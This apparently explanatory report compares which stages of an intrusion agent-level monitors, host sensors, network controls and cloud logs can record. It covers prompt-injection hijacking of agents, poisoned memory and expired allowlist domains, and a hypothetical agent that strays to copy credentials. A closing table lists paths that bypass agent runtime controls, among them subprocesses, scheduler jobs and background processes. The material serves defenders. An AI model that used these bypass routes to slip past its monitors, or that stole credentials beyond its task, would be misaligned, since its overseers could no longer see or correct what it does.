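# Which stages of a cyberattack AI agent monitors can see, and which need host and network controls

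## The stages of an attack and the places a monitor can sit

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on computer systems over many steps. Companies use agents to write and test software, run cloud servers and search internal documents. Attackers use them to break into other people's systems. Security teams have two kinds of record to work from. The first is the agent's own record, which contains its prompts, written reasoning and tool calls. The second comes from sensors on machines, networks and login systems, which organisations already ran before agents existed. An intrusion leaves different traces in each, and at some stages it leaves a trace in only one.

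### How an intrusion proceeds

Security researchers have long described an intrusion as a series of steps, each of which gives the defender a chance to notice it. The best-known early model came from the defence contractor Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) borrowed the term "kill chain" from US military targeting doctrine, divided an intrusion into seven ordered phases, and named a way to detect each one.

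| Phase | What the intruder does | Means of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Researches and selects targets, for example by crawling websites for email addresses | Web analytics |
| Weaponization | Packs an exploit and a remote-access trojan into a file, such as a PDF | Network intrusion detection |
| Delivery | Gets the file to the target by email, website or USB stick | A vigilant user |
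| Exploitation | Triggers the code, usually through a software flaw | Host intrusion detection |
| Installation | Installs a backdoor to keep access | Host intrusion detection |
| Command and control | Opens a channel through which to send orders to the compromised machine and get results back | Network intrusion detection |
| Actions on objectives | Steals or alters data, or moves on to other machines | Audit log |

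The intruder needs every phase to succeed, so a single effective block stops the attack. Hutchins and colleagues also concluded that a defender who detects an attack in a late phase has to assume that all the earlier phases have already succeeded. Even in 2011, no single tool covered the whole chain. None of the tools in the right-hand column can read the intruder's plans, but a monitor on an AI agent may be able to.

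Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) argue, roughly, that seven broad phases are not much help in deciding which sensor to install. Their paper, *MITRE ATT&CK*, sets out the design of the catalogue that most security teams now use. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, began ATT&CK in 2013 as a by-product of testing sensors on part of its own network, and published it in 2015 with nine tactics and 96 techniques. A tactic is a goal that an attacker pursues, and a technique is a way of reaching it. In the 2018 design, the entry for each technique lists the data sources that could reveal it, so a defender can look up which techniques a given sensor might show.

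MITRE's October *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise systems in version 20 of ATT&CK, released on October 13, 2026. Each tactic corresponds to a stage of an intrusion. In short, MITRE defines them as follows.

| Tactic | The attacker's goal |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning the operation |
| Resource Development | Acquire the resources that the operation needs |
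| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, or pass for normal activity |
| Defense Impairment | Break security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is going on |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Learn how the environment is laid out |
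| Lateral Movement | Move from system to system |
| Collection | Gather the data that the attacker wants |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Get the data out |
| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

Older texts list 14 tactics. The difference goes back to April 2026, when version 19 split a tactic named Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that release explain. (MITRE keeps a separate catalogue, ATLAS, for attacks on AI systems themselves.)

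Unlike the phases of the kill chain, the tactics have no fixed order, and MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that not all of them need occur in one intrusion. A company's own coding agent, for example, starts work inside the network with a valid account. If it does harm, it may begin at Discovery or Credential Access, and defences that watch for Initial Access will not detect it.

### How an agent acts on a machine

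A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the program that runs the model, passes on its tool requests and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working environment and the user's request. The model answers with a final message or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its arguments. The harness carries out the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls.

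The most powerful tool on the list is usually the shell, which runs commands as new processes on the machine. Each one is a child of the harness and can start child processes of its own. A one-line command to build a program may launch dozens of compilers, package installers and scripts, but the model receives only the text that the command printed.

Child processes normally run under the same user account as the harness, so they can read whatever that account can read. On a developer's machine, this often includes files with passwords, cloud keys and access tokens. A sandbox can restrict this access, but Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Many users add other tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside data and services. Those tools run outside the sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

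### Four layers of observation

An agent-level monitor is any control that reads an agent's prompts, reasoning or tool calls. A chain-of-thought monitor reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, while other monitors review only the tool calls. A gateway sits on the traffic between the harness and its tool servers, so commands that the harness runs locally do not pass through it. Monitors also differ in when they check actions. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an operator can use their own program to check a tool call before it runs. OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents checked actions after they had happened when SecurityBrief New Zealand reported on it.

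The data available to such a monitor depends heavily on settings. According to Anthropic's documentation, once an administrator turns on telemetry, Claude Code exports an event for each finished tool call. The event gives the tool's name, whether the call succeeded, how long it took, where the permission came from, and the size of the input and output in bytes. It includes the shell command only if the administrator turns on a further option. Claude Code redacts prompts by default and leaves the model's thinking out of the events that record its responses. Reasoning is also hard to obtain from Codex. In Bolin's sample record, the harness receives a summary of the reasoning and an encrypted block, which OpenAI's servers can decrypt.

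A host sensor is software on a machine that records processes, files and system calls. Examples include commercial endpoint detection products and sensors that use eBPF, a facility for running small programs inside the Linux kernel. A typical record includes the time, the machine, the user account, the process and its parent, and the file the process opened or the connection it made.

A network control filters or records traffic between machines. Its basic record is the flow, which lists the source, destination, port, time and number of bytes. Intrusion detection systems also inspect the content of traffic, but encryption hides most of it unless the organisation decrypts it at a proxy. Some network controls also block traffic, such as an outbound allowlist, which refuses connections to any destination not on the list.

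A control-plane log is the record that a cloud, Kubernetes or identity system keeps of who asked it to do what. (Kubernetes is software that many organisations use to run programs across clusters of machines.) An entry typically shows the account, the requested action, the resource, the source address, and whether the system allowed the request.

ATT&CK calls the records from these last three layers "data components". They include process creation, file access, network traffic flow and user account authentication. MITRE lists 106 of them for enterprise systems.

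### One stolen credential file in four logs

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing build. The agent finds `scripts/setup.sh` in the code repository and runs it. The script repairs the build, but it also reads the file that holds the developer's cloud keys and sends the contents over an encrypted connection to an outside address. Two and a half hours later, somebody uses a stolen key. In the illustrative log lines below, the agent-level fields follow Anthropic's documentation, and the others follow ATT&CK's categories of data.

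| Layer | Log line | What the line lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-level monitor, default settings | `14:02:07 tool_name=Bash success=true duration_ms=4180 tool_input_size_bytes=35` | The command, and everything that the script did |
| Agent-level monitor, details switched on | The same, with `full_command="bash scripts/setup.sh"` | Everything that the script did |
| Host sensor | `14:02:05 host=dev-12 user=maria process=curl parent=bash file=/home/maria/.aws/credentials` | The developer's request, and the agent's reason for running the script |
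| Network control | `14:02:05 10.0.4.17 -> 203.0.113.50:443 bytes_out=2314` | The process, the file and the content |
| Control-plane log | `16:31:40 identity=maria action=ListBuckets source=203.0.113.50 result=allowed` | The theft itself; the log has no entry until somebody uses the key |

The theft took place in a child process, so the agent-level line is nearly useless here and a cleverer monitor would not help. If the agent had instead carried out the theft with its own shell command, the detailed line would have shown both the credential file and the outside address. If it had opened the script before running it, the script's text would have entered the prompt, where a monitor could have read it. So what an agent-level monitor can observe depends partly on how the agent does the task.

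The host line comes closest to recording the theft, but legitimate programs, such as the cloud provider's command-line tool, open the same file all day. The line is therefore suspicious only in combination with the process that read the file and the connection that followed. The network line has the least detail, but the network is where the defender could most simply have prevented the loss. An allowlist limited to the company's code and package servers would have blocked the connection, whatever it carried.

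Matching the lines to each other is harder than the table suggests. Claude Code's events do not include the machine's name unless an administrator adds it. An optional tracing feature gives each shell subprocess an identifier that links it to the tool call, but Anthropic describes the feature as meant for programs that read the identifier and report their own activity, and an attacker has no reason to write a script that does this. An analyst would probably have to match the lines using timestamps and the chain of parent processes that leads from `curl` back to the harness.

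### Who holds the agent-level record

The same script could run for quite different reasons, and the reason determines whether the defender has an agent-level line at all.

The defender's own agent may stray without an attacker's involvement. For example, the agent might have written the script itself to copy credentials to a place where it could use them to finish its task. The operator, meaning the organisation that runs the agent, then holds the agent-level record, subject to its logging settings and what the model's provider reveals. As long as the agent stays on the operator's systems, the operator also has the host, network and control-plane records. If the agent strays into somebody else's system, the owner of that system, the victim, has those three kinds of records for its own machines but cannot see the agent's prompts or reasoning.

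An attacker may instead hijack the defender's agent by planting instructions in material the agent reads. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email search that returns a message telling the agent to delete a project folder. In the build case, a line in the repository's documentation telling agents to run `setup.sh` would be enough. (A poisoned script that the agent runs during an ordinary build is a borderline case, since the attacker controls the code but hasn't changed the agent's instructions.) Here too the operator holds the agent-level record, but the part they need is the text that reached the agent from outside. Zhang and colleagues therefore want operators to log retrieved documents, their sources, and tool outputs as well as the user's prompt. In Claude Code, an administrator also has to switch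 on logging of the content of tool outputs.

Finally, an outsider may attack with an agent that the defender does not run. The victim's host, network and control-plane lines could look much as they do in the table, but the attacker holds the agent-level record. If the attacker uses a commercial model, the model's provider may hold one too. Anthropic has used such records to map the activity of 832 banned accounts to ATT&CK, and found that together the accounts had used AI for all 14 tactics in the catalogue at the time. This shows that a provider's records can cover every stage across many attackers, but not how often a provider can reconstruct an attack, because Anthropic selected accounts on which it had enough detail. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, no provider has a record.

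### Coverage and recognition

A monitor can miss a harmful action in two ways. The action may never cross a point where the monitor could record or judge it, which is a failure of coverage. Or the monitor may receive the action but classify it as ordinary work, which is a failure of recognition. In the build example, the agent-level monitor fails on coverage because the theft never appears in a tool call. The host sensor covers the theft but may still fail to recognize it and raise no alert.

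Strom and colleagues illustrate the gap with `ipconfig`, a Windows command that displays a machine's network settings. Attackers run it to learn about the network, and technicians run it to fix connections. Recording each use may be worthwhile, since an investigator can consult the record later, but an alert on each use would give analysts too many to review. Recording `ipconfig` also does not fully cover the technique, because an attacker can get the same details from a different command in PowerShell. Strom and colleagues let each organisation decide whether "coverage" means collecting data on a technique, issuing alerts or blocking it, so a claim to "cover" some share of ATT&CK can mean very little. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* report a case study of 144 detection rules for Windows security logs, which concluded that mapping rules to ATT&CK techniques does not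 by itself show how deep or how good the detection is.

For a single monitor the two quantities multiply:

share of harmful actions detected = share covered × share of the covered actions recognised

Suppose half of the harmful actions in a set of intrusions appear in tool calls and the other half happen inside child processes, which the monitor can't see. If the monitor recognises 90 percent of the harmful tool calls it reads, it detects 45 percent of all the harmful actions. A test on transcripts of tool calls would give a detection rate of 90 percent, because the transcripts contain only what the monitor covers. A better model or a more precise rule can improve recognition of harmful tool calls, but detecting the actions inside child processes requires a sensor somewhere else.

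A monitor that misses half of an attacker's actions may miss fewer than half of the intrusions. Most intrusions consist of many actions, and by the logic of the kill chain, recognising one of them in time to respond can be enough. The monitor's usefulness then depends largely on which stages it misses. A monitor that covers Discovery but not Exfiltration can still give a warning before any data leaves, whereas one that covers only Exfiltration may give its first alert after the data has gone.

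## What catalogues of attack techniques predict, stage by stage

Before any attack, a security team can estimate its coverage by checking each technique in a catalogue against the records it collects. This takes little effort and gives a first prediction of which layer can observe which stage. However, the result can be mistaken for a measured detection rate.

### How a team scores its coverage

One technique in ATT&CK is creating a scheduled task in Windows, which makes a program run at set times. Attackers use it to keep access to a machine. To check whether it covers this technique, a security team looks up the data that could show it, such as process creation, scheduled job creation and changes to the Windows registry. The team then checks that its sensors collect this data and that a detection rule searches the data for the technique. If both are true, the team colours the technique's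 box green on a chart of the catalogue, known as a heatmap. The coverage score is the share of boxes that are green.

ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025) describes two kinds of entry that MITRE added to ATT&CK in version 18. A detection strategy sets out a general approach to detecting a technique, and an analytic gives the detection logic for one platform. According to MITRE, version 20 has 706 techniques and sub-techniques for enterprise systems, with 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics. On paper, almost every enterprise technique has a suggested detection method.

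The team still has to work out which of its tools record the right data. *Sensor Mappings To ATT&CK*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, does this for six common tools. Four of them (Auditd, OSQuery, Sysmon and the Windows event log) record activity on machines, Zeek records network traffic, and CloudTrail records requests to Amazon's cloud. None of the six reads an agent's prompts or tool calls, so the mappings cover the host, network and control-plane layers but not agent-level monitors. Even mapping ordinary sensors takes judgement. The Center's *Example Scenarios* cautions that there is no simple one-to-one mapping between data sources and techniques, and that analysts may disagree.

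A log also has to contain the field the rule searches. The training company SANS describes an analyst who searched web proxy logs for file hashes, which those logs do not contain. Teams using a SANS scorecard therefore rate the quality of their data, the visibility it gives and their detection rules separately.

Even commercial detection products have no rules for much of the ATT&CK catalogue. In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues examined the rules that three products (Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic) had in October 2022. Each product had rules for 48 to 55 percent of the 191 techniques then in ATT&CK, and 53 techniques had no rule in any product. Full coverage is not a sensible target, because the known detection methods for some of the 53 raise too many false alarms. Others take place away from the machines that the products monitor,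 for example on social media, or can be detected only with knowledge of the customer's own systems.

Companies' own installations may cover fewer techniques than the vendors' rulebooks. The security vendor CardinalOps reported that large organisations' central log systems miss 79 percent of ATT&CK techniques, and that on average 13 percent of their rules can never trigger because of missing fields or misconfigured data sources (Supply & Demand Chain Executive, *Enterprise SIEMs Miss 79% of MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*). CardinalOps has a commercial interest in such gaps, but SANS's example shows how a rule can end up unable to trigger.

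### Catalogues made for AI systems

ATT&CK mostly describes attacks on computers, accounts and networks. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has the same structure. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* counts 16 tactics, 14 of which come from ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, which concerns how much of a model the attacker can reach, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in model to practise on.

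MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is growing fast. Version 5.0.0, released in autumn 2025, listed 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 release, or about 170 with sub-techniques. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has also moved to monthly releases. A score against ATLAS therefore means little without a release number. MITRE also grades techniques by the evidence behind them, and "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. A technique marked as covered may therefore be one that no attacker has yet used.

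Many of the newer entries concern agents. Hirschberg (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS for AI Agent Attack Detection*, lists several of them, including:

- poisoning an agent's context, either within one conversation or in the memory that it carries into later ones;
- changing an agent's configuration;
- searching an agent's document index for passwords and keys;
- publishing a poisoned tool for agents to install;
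- using an AI service as a hidden command-and-control channel.

Hirschberg is the chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells sensors for software running in the cloud. He observes that many of these techniques start with text that the agent reads and only later show up in its tool calls, its use of accounts or its activity on the machine. Monitoring a single layer would therefore reveal only part of such an attack. He also estimates that 60 to 70 percent of the agent-related techniques leave evidence while the agent runs. Evidence of the rest lies in configuration settings, such as an account with too many permissions, or in events before the agent ran, such as the poisoning of its training data. No monitor of a running agent can observe those earlier events at any layer.

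ATLAS sorts techniques by goal but does not trace how an attack on an agent unfolds. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) attempts to do so in seven steps. It treats a planted instruction as a kind of malware made of text, which it calls "promptware". The first two columns below summarise the paper's steps. The last column follows from what each layer records.

| Step | What happens | Where a trace could appear |
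|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's context | Agent-level log of retrieved content |
| Privilege escalation | A jailbreak gets the model to do what its training or instructions forbid | Prompt, and perhaps reasoning |
| Reconnaissance | The planted text has the model look for files, tools and other agents within reach | Reasoning and tool calls |
| Persistence | The text stays in a document, a mailbox or the agent's memory | Log of memory writes, edit history of the document |
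| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new orders from the internet | Tool calls, network log |
| Lateral movement | The text spreads to other agents, applications or users | Outgoing messages, tool calls |
| Actions on objective | Data theft, payments, running the attacker's code | Tool calls, plus host and network records once code runs |

Some of these names have a different meaning in ATT&CK, which can make a coverage map inaccurate. In ATT&CK, privilege escalation means gaining higher permissions, and a host sensor or control-plane log can record the change. In promptware, it means getting the model to use its existing permissions in ways it would otherwise refuse, so there is no permission change for the sensor or log to record. A team that marks "privilege escalation" as covered because it has host sensors has covered only the ATT&CK version.

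Brodt and colleagues applied the scheme to 36 incidents and research demonstrations from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract, at least 21 of them pass through four or more steps. The introduction gives 15, but the paper's table of incidents supports the higher number. In that table, 17 cases include persistence and 11 include lateral movement. Only two include command and control and only one includes reconnaissance, so there is very little evidence for predictions about those two steps. The sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, so it shows what is possible but can't be used to estimate how common each step is.

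Two of the cases show how an attack can get around a network control. In a demonstration from October 2024, instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory directed it to fetch new commands from pages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a company's coding agent did the same, the network control probably wouldn't block it, because most companies with coding agents have to allow traffic to GitHub. In an attack on Salesforce's agent product, researchers showed that a domain on the product's allowlist had expired and that anyone could buy it for $5. The allowlist would not have blocked data sent there, because the domain was still approved.

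Brodt and colleagues point out that if the planted text gets the agent to run the attacker's code, that code can begin a conventional intrusion. From then on, ATT&CK describes the attack better than the promptware chain does, and host sensors become more useful.

A position paper by Zhang and colleagues sorts threats to applications built on language models into 14 categories. It also divides the application's work into eight steps, from the user's prompt to the final answer, and lists the records a monitor would need at each. To detect poisoned memory, for example, an operator would log every write to the memory and its author. To detect an agent tricked into flooding a system with requests, the operator would count the tool calls that each prompt triggers.

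Most, but not all, of these records belong to the agent-level layer. Tampering with a model while it runs could appear as another process attaching to the model's memory, which a host sensor would have to detect. Zhang and colleagues don't cover ordinary software flaws, so if an agent broke into a web server through one, their map would help with the instruction that led to the attack but not with the break-in itself. Their position paper also doesn't test how well the proposed records work.

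### A predicted map of stages and layers

None of these catalogues compares agent-level monitors with ordinary sensors at every stage, but a comparison can be inferred from their definitions. The one below assumes that the defender's own agent carries out each stage from the defender's own systems, and that the agent-level monitor receives full commands and tool outputs. "Good" means that most ways of carrying out the stage leave a usable record in that layer, "partial" that some do, and "poor" that few or none do. The ratings don't predict whether the recorded activity would be recognized as an attack.

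| Stage | Agent-level monitor | Host sensor | Network control | Control-plane log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Good: searches and scans start as tool calls | Partial: shows scanning programs, but not research through a hosted search tool | Partial: shows scans, but encryption hides web searches | Poor: public sources need no company account |
| Resource Development | Good: the model writes the exploit or makes the purchase | Partial: shows new files, but not their purpose | Poor: looks like other web traffic | Poor: purchases happen in other companies' systems |
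| Initial Access | Partial: shows planted text, but an agent with a valid account needs no break-in | Partial: shows the effects of an exploit, but a valid login looks normal | Partial: shows the connection, but often not the content | Partial: shows logins, but not software exploits |
| Execution | Partial: shows the command, but not its child processes | Good: records new processes | Poor: running code needs no traffic | Partial: shows jobs started through the cloud or Kubernetes |
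| Persistence | Partial: shows changes made by tool call, including changes to the agent's memory | Good: records new services, scheduled tasks and startup files | Poor: a dormant foothold sends nothing | Partial: shows new accounts and keys |
| Privilege Escalation | Partial: shows the attempt, but not what an exploit does inside a program | Good: shows a process with higher rights than its parent | Poor: the change is usually local | Partial: shows new roles, but not local exploits |
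| Stealth | Partial: reasoning may mention an aim to hide | Partial: shows deleted logs and renamed programs | Partial: shows proxies and unusual ports | Partial: shows logins from unusual addresses |
| Defense Impairment | Partial: shows a command that stops a sensor, but not a script that does | Partial: the record may end when the sensor stops | Poor: shows at most that a sensor has gone quiet | Partial: shows changes to cloud logging, but not to sensors on machines |
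| Credential Access | Partial: shows files that the agent opens itself | Good: shows which process opened which file | Poor: reading a local file needs no traffic | Partial: shows requests to a password vault; other theft appears only when somebody uses the key |
| Discovery | Good: the model has to read the results to use them | Good: records the commands, though administrators run the same ones | Partial: shows internal scans, but not local lookups | Partial: shows requests to list cloud resources |
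| Lateral Movement | Partial: shows logins by tool call, but not those by a script | Partial: a full record needs sensors on both machines | Good: the connection has to cross the network, though the sensor must sit inside it | Partial: shows logins through the central identity system |
| Collection | Partial: shows what the agent reads, but not bulk copying by a script | Good: shows which files a process opens and packs | Partial: shows copying between machines | Partial: shows downloads from cloud storage, if the log includes them |
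| Command and Control | Partial: shows orders that the agent fetches, but not the traffic of a separate program | Partial: ties a connection to a process, but lacks the content | Good: the channel has to cross the network | Poor: the channel seldom uses company accounts |
| Exfiltration | Partial: shows uploads by tool call | Partial: shows the process and the destination, but not what left | Good: data leaving the company's machines has to cross the network | Partial: shows cloud data shared with outside accounts |
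| Impact | Partial: shows destructive commands, but not the work of a script | Good: shows mass changes to files | Partial: shows floods of traffic | Partial: shows deleted cloud resources |

The agent-level monitor does best when the agent needs to think about what it finds. At Discovery, for instance, a script may do the searching, but the results normally have to return to the model before it can choose its next move. Copying a thousand files requires no such decision, so a single script can do it without any of the contents reaching the model. (The exception at Discovery is a script that acts on its own results, as conventional malware does.)

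No tactic is rated above "partial" in the control-plane column because every tactic includes methods that involve no cloud or identity system. But if an intruder uses only stolen cloud keys, the control-plane log could be the best record at most stages, while host sensors might record almost nothing.

Vendors' rules offer a rough check on the host column. In Virkud and colleagues' data, at least one of the three products had a rule for 95 percent of Persistence techniques, 92 percent of those for Privilege Escalation and Impact, and 80 percent of those for Discovery. The shares were lower for Lateral Movement (56 percent), Exfiltration (44 percent) and Resource Development (29 percent). This is close to the predicted pattern, but some of the products also read network data, so the rules don't reflect host data alone. A company with only one product may cover much less, since only one of the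 13 Impact techniques had a rule in all three.

### How the agent-level column changes with the situation

The agent-level column in the map depends most on who runs the agent, because it assumes that the defender does. The other three columns depend on this much less, although an attack from outside has to cross the network boundary and an in-house agent does not.

| Stages | Own agent strays | Own agent is hijacked | Outsider's agent attacks |
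|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance, Resource Development | Often absent; in the log if they occur | The attacker prepares elsewhere, so mostly no record | Victim has no record; provider may have prompts and code |
| Initial Access | No break-in to record at home | Planted text enters the prompt | Victim has no record; provider may have the exploit attempt |
| Execution to Collection | Tool calls, with reasoning that may give the motive | Tool calls, with the outside text that prompted them | Victim has no record; provider may have the commands |
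| Command and Control | Normally absent | New orders appear as fetched text | Victim has no record; provider may have the set-up work |
| Exfiltration, Impact | Tool calls, but not the work of scripts | Tool calls, but not the work of scripts | Victim has no record; provider may have the commands |

A straying agent forms its own plan, so a chain-of-thought monitor may be able to read the plan before the agent acts on it. A hijacked agent's reasoning is less reliable evidence, because the model may mistake the planted instruction for a legitimate part of its task and reason like an agent doing its job. The instruction's origin is stronger evidence, but a monitor that reads only reasoning and tool calls, not tool outputs, can't see it.

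When an outsider attacks, records held by the model's provider would be most valuable for Reconnaissance and Resource Development, where the victim's own sensors record the least. An attacker can spend weeks writing and rehearsing an exploit without sending the victim any traffic, but if they use a hosted model for that work, the provider receives their requests.

### Whether the earliest stages leave a trace

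In *The AI Agent Attack Kill Chain*, Rozen (2026), ARMO's chief executive, argues that the traditional kill-chain advice to stop an attack as early as possible fails for attacks on AI agents, because their earliest stages give no signal at runtime. He divides such an attack into seven stages and calls the first three "silent": reconnaissance, poisoning material that the agent will read, and hijacking the agent's intent. Nothing has executed at that point, he argues, so there is no system call, network connection or API call to record. He advises detecting the attack at the first stage that executes something and working backwards from there.

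He is mostly right about host sensors. A sentence planted in a wiki page looks like any other text in a file, and it may sit there for weeks before an agent retrieves it. When the agent reads it, the model's reasoning changes without starting a new process.

But the claim does not hold for the moment of retrieval. The planted text has to enter the prompt to affect the agent, and an operator can log that text and its source. ARMO's own publications disagree about this. Thirteen days before Rozen's article, Hirschberg listed prompt injection and context poisoning among the techniques that leave evidence at runtime, in the form of instruction-like text from an untrusted source. Rozen's remedy depends on the same evidence. He wants detection software, rather than an analyst, to trace an alert back to the retrieved document and to the event that added it to the index days earlier, which is possible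 only if both were recorded.

Planting the text may also leave a trace. If the attacker edits the company's own wiki, the edit history should show which account made the change and when, but the operator has no record of a change made to a public website.

More accurately, operators can record parts of the early stages but will often fail to recognise them. Rozen himself notes that probing an agent looks like normal use. Setup guides and emails from colleagues are also full of instruction-like text, so a monitor that raised an alert at every imperative sentence would be useless. A log of that text could still be very useful after an alert at a later stage.

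The claim also applies only to hijacked agents. When an outsider's agent attacks a company's network directly, its scans and exploit attempts can appear in the company's logs like any other intruder's. Rozen accepts that the early stages of traditional intrusions are detectable.

### Why equal scores can hide unequal defences

A green box on a heatmap of technique coverage doesn't show how many ways of carrying out a technique a company can detect. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, calls each of these ways an "implementation". For example, an attacker can create a scheduled task with PowerShell, by editing the registry directly, or by running `schtasks.exe`. If a technique has eight known implementations and a company's rules detect two, Feffer records its coverage as 2/8. On the heatmap, this company gets the same green box as one that detects all eight. The Center for Threat-Informed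 Defense reports a case study of the hacking group Volt Typhoon in which high technique coverage hid gaps of this kind.

The box may also rest on one weak rule. Virkud and colleagues reproduce a Carbon Black rule for detecting attackers who erase Windows logs. It looks for a program named `wevtutil.exe` with a command that begins with `cl`, and excludes two strings associated with legitimate use. An attacker who ran a copy of the program under another name would probably escape it. Feffer calls a signal "robust" if attackers find it hard to avoid, and "precise" if it separates malicious activity from normal activity. The two qualities can conflict. Process creation is a robust signal because every attacker who runs a program has to create a process, but it is not precise, because employees create processes whenever they run programs too.

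Many techniques count as covered only because of rules whose alerts analysts may never look at. When Virkud and colleagues removed the rules that vendors rated as low or medium risk, the commercial products' coverage fell from about half of the techniques to about a quarter. They also compared vendors' rules for 37 specific threats, such as malware families. Vendors often gave similar behaviour different ATT&CK labels, so two products can detect the same attack but get credit for different techniques.

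The Center for Threat-Informed Defense calls a technique "ambiguous" if the observable activity does not reveal whether the intent is malicious. For these techniques, a single record is never enough to identify an attack, however good the detection rule. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense (2026) chooses between logs in such cases by scoring them on six measures, including how quickly the data arrives and how much context it adds. An agent's prompts and reasoning might score well on context, since they can show why it ran a command. Coverage maps also have no entry for a combination of actions. As Rozen notes, an agent may be allowed to read a file, query a database and connect to an approved address, and the attack may consist of doing all three in an unusual order.

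Two companies with the same coverage score can have very different levels of protection. Suppose an intruder has to pass through Credential Access, Lateral Movement, Collection and Exfiltration, in that order. Each stage offers two techniques with eight implementations each, and the intruder chooses at random every time. Companies A and B both have rules for four of the eight techniques, so each has a coverage score of 50 percent.

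| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Stages where both techniques have a rule | Credential Access, Lateral Movement | Collection, Exfiltration |
| Implementations that each rule detects | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Chance of passing one of these stages undetected | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Chance of passing both undetected | 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 | 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 |
| Chance of at least one alert | 94% | 44% |
| Earliest possible alert | While the intruder is stealing passwords | Once the intruder has reached the data |

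Company A is more than twice as likely as Company B to detect the intrusion, and its alerts come before the intruder has gathered any data. The coverage score of 50 percent is far below Company A's chance of an alert and slightly above Company B's.

Even these figures assume that the intruder chooses implementations at random. An intruder who knows Company A's rules can, at each stage, pick one of the two implementations the rules miss, which lowers the chance of an alert from 94 percent to zero.

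## Measurements of which agent actions each monitor records

The predictions in the previous section come from definitions, but an installed product may record less than its position in the system allows. Testing this requires a set of known actions, the product's log, and a second record that the product does not control. Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari (2026), in *guardscope*, built such a test for runtime controls, the software that checks an agent's actions as they happen and can allow or refuse them.

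### Fifteen paths and eight placements

An agent's decision can take effect through a tool call sent via a gateway, but the harness can also start a program, open a network connection or hand a job to the system's scheduler. Toyoda and colleagues examined real harnesses and identified 15 such paths. They also had two AI models draft and criticise lists, but the final list is not guaranteed to be complete.

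They then sorted existing products into eight placements. Gateways form the largest group, and very few products work in the kernel.

| Placement | What a control there can read |
|---|---|
| No control | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | Content and headers of the calls that pass through it |
| The same gateway, with direct outbound traffic blocked | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with direct outbound traffic blocked | The same, for more calls |
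| The harness's own permission checks | Tool name, arguments and session context |
| Permission checks plus an HTTP gateway | Everything that the two can read separately |
| Policy engine inside the harness process | Argument values, but not the tool name or session |
| Operating-system kernel | File paths, network addresses and process history, but not the tool or session |

Toyoda and colleagues worked out on paper which of three outcomes applies to each path and placement. An action is "checked" if it crosses a point where the control can evaluate it, "prevented" if something outside the control's policy, such as a network filter, blocks it, and "bypassed" if neither happens. In the table below, "depends" means that the outcome varies with how the operator has set up the system. The harness column covers three placements with identical outcomes: permission checks, permission checks plus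 a gateway, and the in-process policy engine.

| Path | HTTP gateway | HTTP gateway, outbound blocked | Gateway for all tool servers, outbound blocked | Harness | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| File or network operation by the harness process itself | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
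| Subprocess, such as a shell command | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct network connection | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
| Connection to a local program that acts or relays | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool-server call over HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool-server call over pipes (stdio) | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
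| Tool-server call over another local channel | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool-server call made from inside another tool | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Work handed to a sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or other system service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Background process that outlives the tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
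| Model output that the harness acts on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the harness | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

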